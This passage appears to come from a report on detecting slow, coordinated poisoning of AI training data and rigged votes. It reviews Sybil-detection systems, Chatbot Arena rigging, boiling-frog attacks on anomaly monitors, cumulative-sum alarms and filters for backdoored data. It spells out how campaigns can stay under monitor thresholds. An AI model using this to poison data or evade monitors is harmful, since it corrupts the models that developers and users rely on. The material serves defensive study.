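Facebook had this problem with "likes" on the pages that businesses and other organizations use to reach the public. An operator who sells likes needs many accounts to like the same page, because each account can like it only once. Accounts are hard to get in large numbers, so he reuses them for one customer after another.

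*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for the pattern that this reuse creates. It treats a group as suspicious if at least a set number of accounts liked at least a set number of the same pages, and liked each page within a short time of each other. Each page has its own time window, so likes for different customers still count together even if the operator waits a few months between them. The system also allows for accounts that skip some of the pages.

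Beutel and colleagues use example settings of 20 accounts, five pages and one week to show how this limits an operator. Facebook keeps the real settings secret. Without CopyCatch, an operator with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages to promote could add 100,000 likes at once. With it, every account could like the same four pages, but no more than 19 accounts could like each of the other 96, which makes 5,824 likes in total (calculated with their formula).

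But he could then add 19 more likes to each page every week without forming a suspicious group. At that rate, all 1,000 accounts could like all 100 pages within about a year. That delay would ruin a business that promises quick delivery, but it would matter little to someone who has planned a two-year campaign.

Facebook ran CopyCatch on billions of likes, and its staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups from those it found in February 2013. All 22 had produced likes by deceit, but only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had generated the likes in 13 groups, and the remaining four involved other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most of the groups therefore consisted of real people's accounts that someone else was misusing. CopyCatch found these accounts because they acted together, which a check on whether each one belonged to a real person would have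 missed.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, records who acted, when, and on what target or from what IP address. Two accounts' actions match if they share the target or address and fall within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The system then measures how similar the accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

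**similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions by the two accounts**

If two accounts each act ten times and six actions match, there are 14 distinct actions and the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. SynchroTrap joins similar accounts into groups and flags groups above a certain size. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists checked a random sample of the flagged accounts and found that more than 99% were malicious. That figure doesn't measure how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

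Cao and colleagues give two reasons that malicious accounts act together. Operators have a limited number of computers and limited time to use them, so many accounts act from the same few addresses. Their customers also set deadlines, such as a certain number of likes within a few days. Someone who poisons training data slowly still has to pay for computers, but has no such deadline. Some sellers of Facebook likes spread them over longer periods and mix in likes for popular pages. Facebook's detection algorithms worked poorly against these sellers.

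*EVILCOHORT* (2015) suggests that shared computers can be enough to reveal coordinated accounts. Its system found accounts controlled by botnets, networks of hijacked computers, even when the accounts posted nothing malicious. Accounts that people run by hand are harder to detect than ordinary automated abuse, according to *TrollMagnifier*, a study of state-sponsored accounts on Reddit. Such accounts join discussions with real users as well as with each other.

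### How much overlap is suspicious

A defender can drop the time windows and count the pages two accounts have in common. This works better against a slow campaign, because waiting doesn't remove a shared page from the record. The calculations here use invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 pages and each account comments on 50 of them. If two accounts choose their pages independently and every page is equally likely, each of the first account's pages has a 50 in 10,000 chance of being among the second's, so they share 0.25 pages on average. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so even unlikely overlaps will occur by chance in some of them.

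| Pages in common | Chance for one pair | Expected pairs among a million independent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 22% | 111 billion |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 980 million |
| 5 or more | 4.6 in a million | 2.3 million |
| 8 or more | 1 in 10 billion | 50 |
| 10 or more | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.02 |

Millions of innocent pairs of accounts would have five pages in common, although that many would look damning to someone comparing only two accounts. Innocent pairs would almost never share ten or more. The Poisson approximation puts the chance of a given pair doing so at about 2 in 10 trillion, which is higher than the exact figure but still gives only about 0.1 false pairs in the whole population.

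Real people favor popular pages rather than choosing at random. Suppose 40 of each account's 50 comments go to the 200 most popular pages. Two independent accounts then share about eight pages on average, and about a quarter of all pairs share ten or more. A test that flags pairs with ten or more shared pages, which seemed to produce almost no false alarms under random choice, would flag more than 100 billion pairs.

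A defender can correct for this by giving more weight to obscure pages. Two accounts that both commented on a neglected plumbing blog have more in common than two that commented on the day's biggest news story. Comparing when the accounts commented can also help. If comments were spread evenly over a year, two accounts that shared eight popular pages would almost never have commented on any of them within an hour of each other. But if everyone comments on a story during its first day, the two accounts would do so on 0.65 pages out of the eight, on average. Timing therefore helps least with the pages that cause most of the false alarms.

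The test also fails if an operator's accounts never comment on the same page. Forty independent accounts would have about 195 overlaps on average, so having none would be strange. But a defender could use that clue only after suspecting those forty accounts. A million honest accounts contain a great many groups of forty that happen to share no pages, and nothing makes the operator's group stand out.

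A defender may still detect such a campaign if its accounts make the same claim, use the same payment card or connect through the same network. The defender could start with all the accounts that praised the water filter, then check that much smaller group for shared cards or connections.

This only works if someone can see the activity of all the accounts. A company that collects votes on its own chatbot can, but the owner of a single blog may see only one or two of an operator's comments. A large hosting company or comment service could compare accounts across its own sites.

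### Contributions that push the same way

A defender can also compare the effect each account's data would have on the model. This idea comes from *federated learning*, a way of training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. A central server averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it out again. Because the data stays on the devices, the server can't check it for poison.

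In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh showed how vulnerable federated learning is to Sybils. They trained a model to read handwritten digits using ten honest participants, who each held examples of a single digit, and two Sybils, whose data consisted of 1s labeled as 7s. The model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. With one Sybil, the attack worked on 35.9% of the 1s. The two Sybils succeeded because, although they made up only a sixth of the participants, they outnumbered the one honest participant who had any 1s. An operator who targets a rarely rated product has the same advantage.

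Their defense, FoolsGold, relies on the Sybils' common aim. The server adds up the changes that each participant has sent over time and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity. Two totals that point the same way score 1, and two unrelated ones score about 0. The server then gives participants with unusually similar totals less influence on the model. FoolsGold compares directions because a Sybil can easily change the size of its contribution, but changing the direction makes the attack less effective. Adding up the history also helps against slow attacks, because random differences between contributions tend to cancel out while the effect of the shared aim accumulates.

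Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and Amazon reviews. They report that it outperformed earlier defenses against mislabeled data and backdoors. Unlike some of those defenses, it works without an estimate of how many attackers there are. But it requires at least one honest participant with data on each subject, and the server must have access to each participant's individual changes, which some federated systems hide to protect privacy.

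The comparisons also take a lot of computation when there are many participants. According to *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), the computation FoolsGold needs grows with the square of the number of participants, because it compares every pair. A thousand participants form about 500,000 pairs, and a million form about 500 billion, as in the overlap test.

A chatbot company could adapt this by calculating how each account's votes would change the model and looking for accounts that push it the same way. Fung and colleagues did not test this, but it could work if false votes all push the model in one direction, as Hillel and colleagues suggested, because FoolsGold measures that agreement. However, an account that casts only five votes leaves little to compare, and honest fans of the same water filter would also push the model the same way.

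### Evidence closer to AI training

Rigged votes can already distort how people judge AI models. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by having visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on it under ideal conditions to estimate the most a rigger could achieve. With 20,000 false votes, a rigger raised a model by about four places on average by voting only when it appeared, and by about ten by also voting on comparisons between other models. Votes between two rivals can help a third model because the site calculates all the scores together.

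A site that looks only for accounts that always favor one model could miss the more effective rigger, who casts many votes in which that model doesn't appear. Limiting the number of votes per account wouldn't help much either, since 20,000 votes spread over 500 accounts and a year come to less than one a week from each. The site would have to compare accounts' voting patterns across all the models, or link the accounts through their networks.

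GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has a similar problem with stars, which users give to projects they like. Stars can affect training data because a developer may treat them as a sign of quality when choosing code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes StarScout, a system that searches public records for unusual patterns of starring. The researchers say that these patterns alone don't justify removing a project or account, and that GitHub would usually need private evidence such as IP addresses. They add that even if StarScout were about 99% precise, it would wrongly accuse around 180 projects of buying stars.

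AI companies have private evidence about their own users. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called *distillation*. The accounts were taking data out of Claude rather than trying to change it, so this wasn't data poisoning, but Anthropic had to solve the same problem of connecting accounts that were meant to look separate.

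| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says connected the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and details attached to requests |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Details attached to requests, which matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Details attached to requests, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

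Anthropic says it also used IP addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Many of the prompts would have looked harmless individually, but they stood out because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts were harder to connect because they were of different types and reached Claude by different routes.

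These findings come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused and hasn't published the underlying records. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by publication. Anthropic also hasn't said how many campaigns it missed or how many honest accounts it wrongly suspected.

If Anthropic's report is accurate, a chatbot company can link thousands of accounts to one another, sometimes early enough to respond. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the campaigns were large, averaging more than 600 exchanges per account. Forty accounts casting five false votes each would not cause a surge in traffic, and on a free service there would be no payment cards to compare.

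### When independence becomes cheap

Each of these methods depends on operators taking shortcuts, and critics can argue that operators no longer need to. An operator can buy accounts with a real history, and a language model can give each one its own style and interests. Cao and colleagues' SybilRank paper mentions a report that 1.5 million fake or hijacked Facebook accounts were already on sale in February 2010. It also cites an experiment in which Facebook's automated defenses caught only 20% of the fake accounts researchers had set up.

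Customers of AI companies can also obtain large numbers of accounts. Anthropic says one service reselling access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed its customers' traffic together and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. That is close to the 21,000 accounts estimated earlier for planting a bias through web comments. Chatbot accounts differ from blog accounts, but the comparison suggests that needing so many accounts wouldn't by itself make such a campaign impossible.

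This objection is strongest against methods that compare writing style or timing, since software can easily vary both. It is weaker against methods that use payment and network records, because a language model can't supply a separate bank card or internet connection for every account. The operator has to pay for those, so checking these records makes a campaign more expensive even when the campaign goes undetected.

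The accounts' common purpose is the hardest sign of coordination to remove. They can all write differently and visit different pages, but the campaign achieves nothing unless they push the model toward the same claim. However, honest people also agree with each other. Suppose one in a thousand of a platform's million users likes the water filter and says so. If forty Sybils join them, 1,040 accounts make the claim and fewer than 4% of them are fake. A defender can use a shared claim to decide where to look, but not to determine which accounts have the same operator. When malicious accounts are this rare, even an accurate test can flag mostly honest ones.

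### The cost to honest users

The records that best expose an operator also reveal the most about everyone else. To link accounts over a two-year campaign, a company has to keep IP addresses, payment details and activity histories for two years, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Searching across several websites is even more intrusive, because it could link the names one person uses on a health forum and a political blog.

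Many honest people's accounts also look connected. Families, students and office workers share internet connections, and a parent's card may pay for several accounts. Cao and colleagues found that people open extra accounts for pranks and online games, or to hide their identity from people they know. Real users react badly when a social network suspends them by mistake, which is one reason the group's system, SybilRank, ranks accounts for human inspection instead of suspending them automatically.

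A company that trains a model can leave a suspected group's votes out of the training data without banning anyone, so wrongly suspected users can keep using the chatbot. Mistakes would still do some harm, because they would be hard to notice and appeal. People who share an internet connection often also share a town, school or language, so the model would learn less about the preferences of those groups.

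## Watching the data over time

A defender can also look for a campaign by counting similar comments over time, without linking any accounts. If comments praising a water filter normally average 100 a week, then average 115 for three months, something has changed, even if every comment looks ordinary and no accounts appear connected. Counting also intrudes less on honest users because it needs only each comment's text and date, not IP addresses or payment records.

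The weakness of watching data over time is the baseline, because a slow campaign gradually becomes part of it. Network security researchers demonstrated this problem more than a decade before chatbots became a concern. Their experiments didn't use data for language models, but they are still the best evidence on how slow poisoning affects a monitor.

### Raising traffic a little each week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a monitor meant to help internet providers detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. It treats those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when they leave too much traffic unexplained. Because traffic changes over time, the provider retrains the monitor every week on the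 previous week's data, after removing anything that set off an alarm.

The attacker in the study controls one entry point to the network and wants to send a flood along one route. He first adds junk traffic to that route, mostly when it is already busy. This increases the variation on the route, so PCA comes to treat large swings there as normal.

The team used traffic records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs, which measured its traffic every five minutes. A monitor trained on clean data missed 3.67% of simulated floods. After one week of junk traffic that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An increase of about 18% made it miss half.

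In the slow version, which the team called Boiling Frog, the attacker raised traffic by a fixed percentage each week. At 5% a week, the monitor missed half the floods after three weeks, and at 15% a week it missed more than 70%. Three weeks of 5% growth leave traffic about 16% above its starting level, close to the 18% needed in a single week. The attacker still has to reach nearly the same level, but no week differs much from the one before. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the monitor rejected only about 5% of the junk. At 15% a week it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoned monitor accepted nearly all of it.

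These slow attacks ran on simulated traffic that was steady from week to week. The team had six months of real records, but these varied too much for the monitor to work consistently even without an attack. The simulation made detection easier, which strengthens the finding that the monitor failed. But the experiment doesn't show how a slow attack looks when real traffic is also changing.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that letting PCA use more patterns did not help. Their ANTIDOTE defence instead replaces the statistics inside the monitor. Ordinary PCA looks for patterns with the greatest variance, which a few extreme measurements can change greatly. ANTIDOTE measures spread by the *median absolute deviation*, the typical distance of a measurement from the middle one, which extreme values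 barely affect. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians. The team reports that poisoning had little effect on this version, and that it performed about as well as the original when there was no attack.

Medians protect a monitor when most of its measurements haven't been tampered with, but a campaign of planted comments can affect every week. Suppose the number of planted comments increases by one each week. The average of the previous eight weeks is then 4.5 comments below the current week's count, and so is the median. An operator who adds something to every measurement shifts the median as much as the average.

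### Frog-boiling

Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues showed in *The Frog-Boiling Attack* that a similar approach defeats monitors that check each new item against the ones already accepted. They attacked network coordinate systems, which give every computer in a peer-to-peer network a position on an imaginary map. The distance between two positions is used to estimate how long a message between those computers will take. Each computer calculates its position from what others report, so a computer that sends false reports can make others miscalculate theirs.

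Earlier researchers had proposed rejecting any report that differed too much from past ones. Chan-Tin and colleagues tested attackers that repeatedly sent slightly false reports, each below the limit for rejection and all wrong in the same direction. On PlanetLab, a worldwide network for experiments, 5% of the computers were attackers. The typical error in estimated delays was 28% after two hours and 57% after 14 hours, compared with 11% without attackers. Attackers that sent random false reports, in a system with no defence, had raised the error to at most 22%.

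The team then attacked two stronger defences. One used a group of trusted computers that communicated only with each other and set the limits for everyone else. The other had witnesses confirm each computer's reported position. Slightly false reports got past both, and in each case the attackers split the map into two clusters. Against the defence with trusted computers, this barely changed the typical error across the network, so someone watching only that figure would have noticed little. A chatbot's average scores could likewise stay steady while its answers about one brand changed.

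Chan-Tin and colleagues conclude that statistical rejection and reputation cannot secure these systems, because any such system must accept some change. That conclusion is too broad to apply to all monitors. The coordinate system they attacked treats computers as balls joined by springs, so a defender can check whether their movements obey the laws of motion, which poisoned data cannot change. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, also argue that some monitors are robust. They studied neural networks that keep learning from the readings of industrial control systems. Physical limits probably help here too, since a pump or valve can behave in only a limited number of ways.

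A defender who monitors opinions, such as how many people like a water filter, can't derive the baseline from physical laws. It has to come from the data or from an outside source, for example sales.

### How far poison can move a baseline

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the monitor keeps. Suppose it holds 1,000 past measurements and accepts a new one only if it lies within a distance *θ* of their average. The attacker places each new measurement exactly at that limit, and the monitor adds it to the average. If the monitor never discards anything, each poisoned measurement moves the average less than the one before, and moving it a distance *D* takes about this many:

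**poisoned measurements = 1,000 × (e^(D/θ) − 1)**

If the monitor instead keeps only the latest 1,000 measurements, the honest ones soon drop out and the average moves at a nearly constant speed.

| Distance the attacker moves the average | Poison needed if the monitor keeps everything | Poison needed if it keeps the latest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × *θ* | 1,700 | 690 |
| 3 × *θ* | 19,000 | 1,700 |
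| 5 × *θ* | 147,000 | 2,700 |

Keeping all past data is therefore much safer, but it also makes the monitor adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the comments. After some years, the monitor would be comparing new comments with an outdated baseline.

The table assumes that the attacker supplies every new measurement. Any honest measurements pull the average back, more strongly the further it has moved. If the attacker supplies a share *p* of the new data, the average stops moving at a distance of *θ* × *p*/(1 − *p*). With 5% of the data, he can move it by only about 0.05 *θ*, however long he continues. With half, he can move it by the full *θ*, at which point the monitor starts rejecting honest data as abnormal. This limit is reassuring for popular subjects, where a campaign supplies a small share of what people write, but forty accounts could easily write more than half of the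 text about an obscure product.

The calculation suits a monitor that examines comments one at a time. A weekly count is different because planted comments add to the honest ones, so every week's total is too high and no unaffected week pulls the average back down. The attacker on the Abilene network had the same advantage, because his junk traffic was added to everyone else's.

### Adding up small excesses

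Quality-control engineers have long used a method for finding small, lasting changes, the *cumulative sum* test. It keeps a running total, *S*, of how far each week's count exceeds what is normal:

**S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − mean − k)**

Here *x*(*t*) is the count in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance that the defender subtracts each week so that ordinary variation does not build up. If the total, *S*, would fall below zero, it restarts from zero. The alarm goes off when *S* reaches a threshold, *h*.

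In this invented example, posts pushing one claim average 100 a week with a standard deviation of 10, so about two weeks in three fall between 90 and 110. The defender sets *k* at 7.5 and *h* at 50. A week with 112 posts raises *S* to 4.5. A second week with 96 posts would bring *S* to −7, so the defender resets it to zero. A third week with 118 posts raises it to 10.5.

If an operator now adds 15 posts a week, *S* rises by an average of 7.5 a week after the allowance is subtracted. It reaches 50 in about seven weeks, when the operator has planted roughly 110 posts. A defender who looked at each week separately would have to set the alarm at 137 posts in a week to get false alarms as rarely as this test does, and that alarm would take about 72 weeks on average to go off.

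If the operator adds only five posts a week, *S* tends to fall, because five is less than the allowance. Only a run of busy weeks can set off the alarm. This takes about 142 weeks on average, so a one-year campaign would usually go undetected, and a two-year campaign would have roughly an even chance of being detected.

These waiting times come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

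**average weeks to an alarm = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)**

In this formula, Δ is the number of extra posts minus *k*, divided by the standard deviation, and *b* is *h* divided by the standard deviation, plus 1.166. For 15 extra posts, Δ is 0.75 and *b* is 6.166, so the formula gives 7.3 weeks.

This constrains a real campaign more when people write little about the subject. Getting 250 comments into a training set took an estimated 6,300 posted comments, or about 61 a week for two years. On a subject with 100 posts a week, that would normally set off the alarm in the first week or two. On a subject with 10,000 posts a week and the same 10% variation, 61 more would make no visible difference. Subjects that few honest people write about are the easiest to poison, but they are also the easiest to monitor by counting posts, provided somebody thinks to monitor them.

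### Fixed and moving baselines

The example so far compares every week with a fixed mean of 100. Many monitors update the mean instead, which can hide a campaign completely.

Suppose the operator plants one post in the first week, two in the second, three in the third and so on. With a fixed baseline, *S* stays at zero until the eighth week, when the extra posts first exceed the allowance. It then climbs faster each week and, leaving aside random variation, reaches 50 in week 17, by which time the operator has planted 153 posts.

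If the defender recalculates the mean every week from the previous eight weeks, the current week is only 4.5 posts above it, which is less than the allowance of 7.5. *S* therefore stays at zero unless random variation pushes it up. After a year the operator has planted 1,378 posts and is adding 52 a week, which makes the claim about 50% more common than at the start, and the monitor may still not have raised an alarm.

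A longer baseline helps because a campaign must grow more slowly to stay within the allowance. If the baseline covers *w* weeks and the campaign grows by *g* posts a week, the current week is ahead of the mean by up to *g*(*w* + 1)/2. With an eight-week baseline, an operator can grow the campaign by up to 1.67 posts a week and stay within the allowance, which adds up to about 2,300 posts in a year. With a one-year baseline, the limit is 0.28 a week, or about 390 posts in the first year. Both baselines restrict how fast the campaign grows but not the level it eventually reaches, whereas a fixed baseline does limit that level.

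But the fixed baseline would also have raised an alarm in week 17 if the filter had become more popular at the same pace. A defender could run both, using the moving baseline to notice sudden bursts and a fixed one to measure every few months how far the data on the subject has shifted since a date before the suspected campaign. A person would have to decide whether the change is genuine before resetting the fixed baseline. Otherwise each new baseline would include whatever the campaign had added, as the provider's weekly retraining did.

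### Watching thousands of subjects

Siegmund's approximation gives one false alarm about every 9,200 weeks, or 177 years, when there is no campaign. But a defender does not know which subject an operator will choose, so they would have to monitor many. Monitoring 10,000 subjects this way would produce about one false alarm a week.

One remedy is to raise the threshold, *h*. The next table compares the original value with one chosen to give about one false alarm a year across all 10,000 subjects.

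| Extra posts a week | Average wait with *h* = 50 | Average wait with *h* = 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm on one subject) | 9,200 weeks | 530,000 weeks |
| 5 | 142 weeks | 630 weeks |
| 10 | 17 weeks | 28 weeks |
| 15 | 7 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 20 | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |

For the busier campaigns this is worthwhile, since false alarms become more than fifty times rarer and detection takes a few weeks longer. But the faintest campaign now takes 12 years to detect on average. No threshold allows both wide monitoring and the detection of very faint campaigns.

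One false alarm a week would be tolerable if an analyst could clear it in a day, but the real number would be much higher. The approximation assumes that weekly counts are independent and follow a bell curve, whereas people write in bursts. A television report or a popular video can raise a subject's count for a month, and across 10,000 subjects this happens all the time.

### What a defender can count

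Producing the weekly count of a claim means recognising the same assertion in different words, which requires a language model or a similar program to group the posts. If an operator varies the wording enough that the program misses a third of the planted posts but none of the honest ones, the defender counts only ten of 15 extra posts, and the average wait for detection rises from seven weeks to 17. Switching to a better program can also shift every count at once, so the defender has to run the new program on the old data before comparing counts.

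Counting *sources* is easier. A defender can record how many websites carry a claim, or how many pages link to a domain. DFRLab's counts of Pravda articles in Common Crawl, for example, rose so steeply that the increase was clear without a statistical test. Forty accounts on forty respectable blogs would change such counts much less.

Edits have the best records. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article with its date and the account that made the change, so a defender can reconstruct the weekly count for any claim or link years later. A chatbot company can do the same with its stored votes, because it knows when each one arrived. For votes, it makes sense to track the share that favour a brand rather than the number, since the number rises whenever the chatbot gains users.

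Web comments are harder to date. Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. If a crawler found 12 comments on a page in March and 15 in May, three arrived in between. This comparison directly targets planted comments, but using it to discard pages would also remove harmless ones, because every lively discussion gains comments between crawls. Image hashes had a similar problem, since most of the changes they rejected were harmless.

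The comparison would be more useful for counting. A defender could collect only the new comments from each pair of copies, group them by claim and run the cumulative sum test on the totals. Each comment could be dated only to the interval between two crawls, which would add to the detection delay, and some pages may be crawled too rarely to help. The defender would also need the raw crawls.

Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering by *provenance*, the record of where each item came from. A pipeline could flag or give less weight to pages that let strangers post without an account. That would probably push operators towards sites that require accounts, where they would at least leave more evidence. A fuller record could include when a crawler first found each passage and whether it came from the page's author or a commenter. After an alarm, the defender could use this record to find and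 remove the suspect passages without discarding everything else on the subject.

The team tested neither proposal. There also seems to be no published test of the cumulative sum method on claims in a language model's training data, although everything needed for one is available. Researchers could plant a simulated campaign in old crawls, as Graf and colleagues did to estimate the inclusion probability, and measure how many weeks of text a monitor needs to detect it.

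A laboratory that trains on a crawl archive can track a claim better than any single website can, because the archive brings together pages from many sites. In the example, 15 extra posts a week are easy to find on one site, but if they are spread over 15 sites, each gets only one and no single site would notice. WordPress is the software behind 85.2% of the pages with comments in Graf and colleagues' sample, but many separate owners run it, so using the same software doesn't give anyone a combined count.

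### Telling a campaign from real news

A count can show that more people are praising a water filter, but not why. Rubinstein and colleagues noted in 2009 that a learning monitor cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. They were writing about drift in traffic volumes, but opinions drift for many more reasons, including new products, price cuts and scandals.

Comparing a subject with similar ones rules out some innocent explanations for a change. Suppose a television programme about lead in tap water brings every brand of filter an extra 30 posts a week. A monitor tracking only one brand would raise an alarm in the third week. If the defender first subtracts the average change for four rival brands, the shared increase cancels out and only a change specific to one brand remains. The subtraction makes the monitor somewhat less accurate, because the rivals' counts vary too. With the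 same settings, and assuming that the five brands vary independently, false alarms would come about once every 2,100 weeks instead of once every 9,200.

A favorable review of one filter would still look like a campaign, because praise for its rivals would not rise too. The defender can then check whether a known event came before the rise, and whether the rise fades. Interest in a review usually fades within weeks, while a contractor who is paid by the month keeps posting. News also tends to bring complaints and questions along with the praise. None of these signs is reliable against a careful operator, who can start posting when a real review appears and include a few complaints.

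An operator could also exploit the monitor. If a defender discards all praise for a brand whenever the count looks suspicious, a rival can plant obviously fake praise for that brand and get the brand's honest reviews thrown out too. Rubinstein and colleagues planned to study similar attacks on their traffic monitor, where the poison is meant to cause false alarms rather than hide an attack.

For these reasons, it is better to investigate after an alarm than to delete data. The alarm narrows the search to one claim and a few weeks, and the platform can then check the accounts behind those posts for coordination. If the accounts are unconnected, the most likely explanation is that people have started to like the filter.

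## Inspecting the content and the trained model

A developer who downloads a text collection or a finished model may have only the text or weights to inspect, without account records or reliable dates. Poison that changes a model's behavior is present in the training data and alters the weights, so many defenses look for signs of it there. They work well when the poison looks strange or has a dramatic effect, but the poison in a slow campaign looks ordinary and has subtle effects.

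### Filters for unusual items

The simplest filter removes outliers. A program converts each comment into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The defender averages the lists, measures each comment's distance from the average and discards the most distant comments. A perplexity filter instead discards text that a language model predicts badly. Both filters should catch gibberish, but they are unlikely to catch a comment saying that a cartridge lasted a year, because honest customers write the same thing.

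Defenders can use *spectral signatures* to look for a trait that poisoned items share. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every item through it and records the *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally before its output. After subtracting the average, the defender finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each item by its squared distance along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring items and retrains on the rest.

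This works only if the poison causes more variation than anything honest does. Suppose honest activations have a standard deviation of 1 in the direction where they vary most, and the poisoned items, a share *ε* of the data, are all shifted by a distance *d* in another direction. The shift adds this much variance:

**added variance = ε × (1 − ε) × d²**

To match the honest variance of 1, the poison needs the shifts in this table, which is an illustration and not a measurement.

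| Poisoned share of the data | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 32 |
| 0.001% | 316 |

A simple method would find comments that lie 316 standard deviations from honest text. A defender who already suspects that a particular topic is being targeted can improve the odds of detection by examining only the text about it. If 40 of the 1,040 comments praising a water filter come from Sybils, the required shift falls to about five standard deviations, which is still large for comments written to resemble the other thousand.

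*Activation clustering* also starts by recording activations, but it takes one category at a time, such as all the emails labeled as safe. The defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions, splits them into two groups and checks whether one group is suspiciously small or compact. Poisoned items may form their own group because the model relied on the trigger to give them the same label as the other items.

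Web text has no such labels, so the defender has to choose the categories. The program also returns two groups whether or not any of the text is poisoned. Given a million comments about kitchens, it might separate those about recipes from those about appliances, and forty planted comments would end up in the appliance group.

### Poison that looks like good data

All these filters get weaker when an attacker knows about them, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They placed poisoned items close together, so the items looked like a genuine group rather than scattered outliers. The experiments used classifiers far simpler than a chatbot, but a campaign in which many accounts repeat one claim naturally produces such groups.

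In some attacks, called *indirect poisoning*, the planted text doesn't contain the behavior it causes, so a reviewer who read every planted document would find nothing to object to. Graf and colleagues cite *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025), which showed that pretraining data that looks harmless can produce malicious behavior.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described a related effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They had a model with a preference, such as a fondness for owls, write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect depended on both models having started from the same weights, so it mainly concerns developers who train on text written by related models. Someone posting comments by hand has no obvious way to use it.

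Fact-checking each claim would help against some planted text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, note that existing filters look for spam or toxic language and aren't built to recognize a plausible statement that contradicts an established fact. They recommend selecting and weighting data so that a model is not repeatedly trained on the same plausible falsehood. This could work for a claim about the boiling point of water, but not for a claim about which water filter is best, because there is no established fact to check it against.

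Graf and colleagues suggest that a pipeline could separate comments from the main text instead of scoring whole pages, then either drop the comments or filter them by separate standards. This doesn't require judging whether claims are true. Dropping every comment would close this route completely, but would also remove a large amount of honest conversation. Filtering would keep more of it, but well-written praise would probably pass.

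### Why overall scores make a poor alarm

Developers routinely measure how well a new model predicts clean text that it hasn't trained on. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) shows why a small amount of poison may worsen this score too little to be noticed.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a measure of prediction error. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with the fully trained model at the bottom of a valley. The ground there is almost level, so a short step in any direction barely raises the loss. For a smooth valley and a small poison rate *ε*, Halder and colleagues prove that:

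**change in weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹g**

**increase in clean-data loss ≈ ε² × a constant**

Here *g* is the direction and strength of the poison's pull on the weights, and *H* describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If an attacker uses a tenth as much poison, the weights move a tenth as far, but the loss rises only a hundredth as much. There is no reason to expect the model's preference between two brands to be flat at that minimum, so it can shift in proportion to the weights. As the dose falls, the damage to the overall score therefore shrinks much faster than the planted preference does.

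Real models didn't follow the smooth case exactly. The team trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison. The poison consisted of chat transcripts in which a trigger led to gibberish or French. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained for the same time. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, *C* × *ε*^*a*, but the exponent *a* was not 2 or any other whole number.

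The exponent also changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The team reports that it is near 1 early in training, then falls toward 0 in smaller models and rises toward a value between 1 and 2 in larger ones.

An exponent below 2 makes the overall score more sensitive to small doses than it is in the smooth case. The next table shows how much this could help a defender. It starts from an invented example in which poisoning 1% of the data raises perplexity by 1%, and extends it down to a poison rate of 0.001%.

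| Exponent | Rise in perplexity at 0.001% poison |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001% |
| 1.5 | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% |

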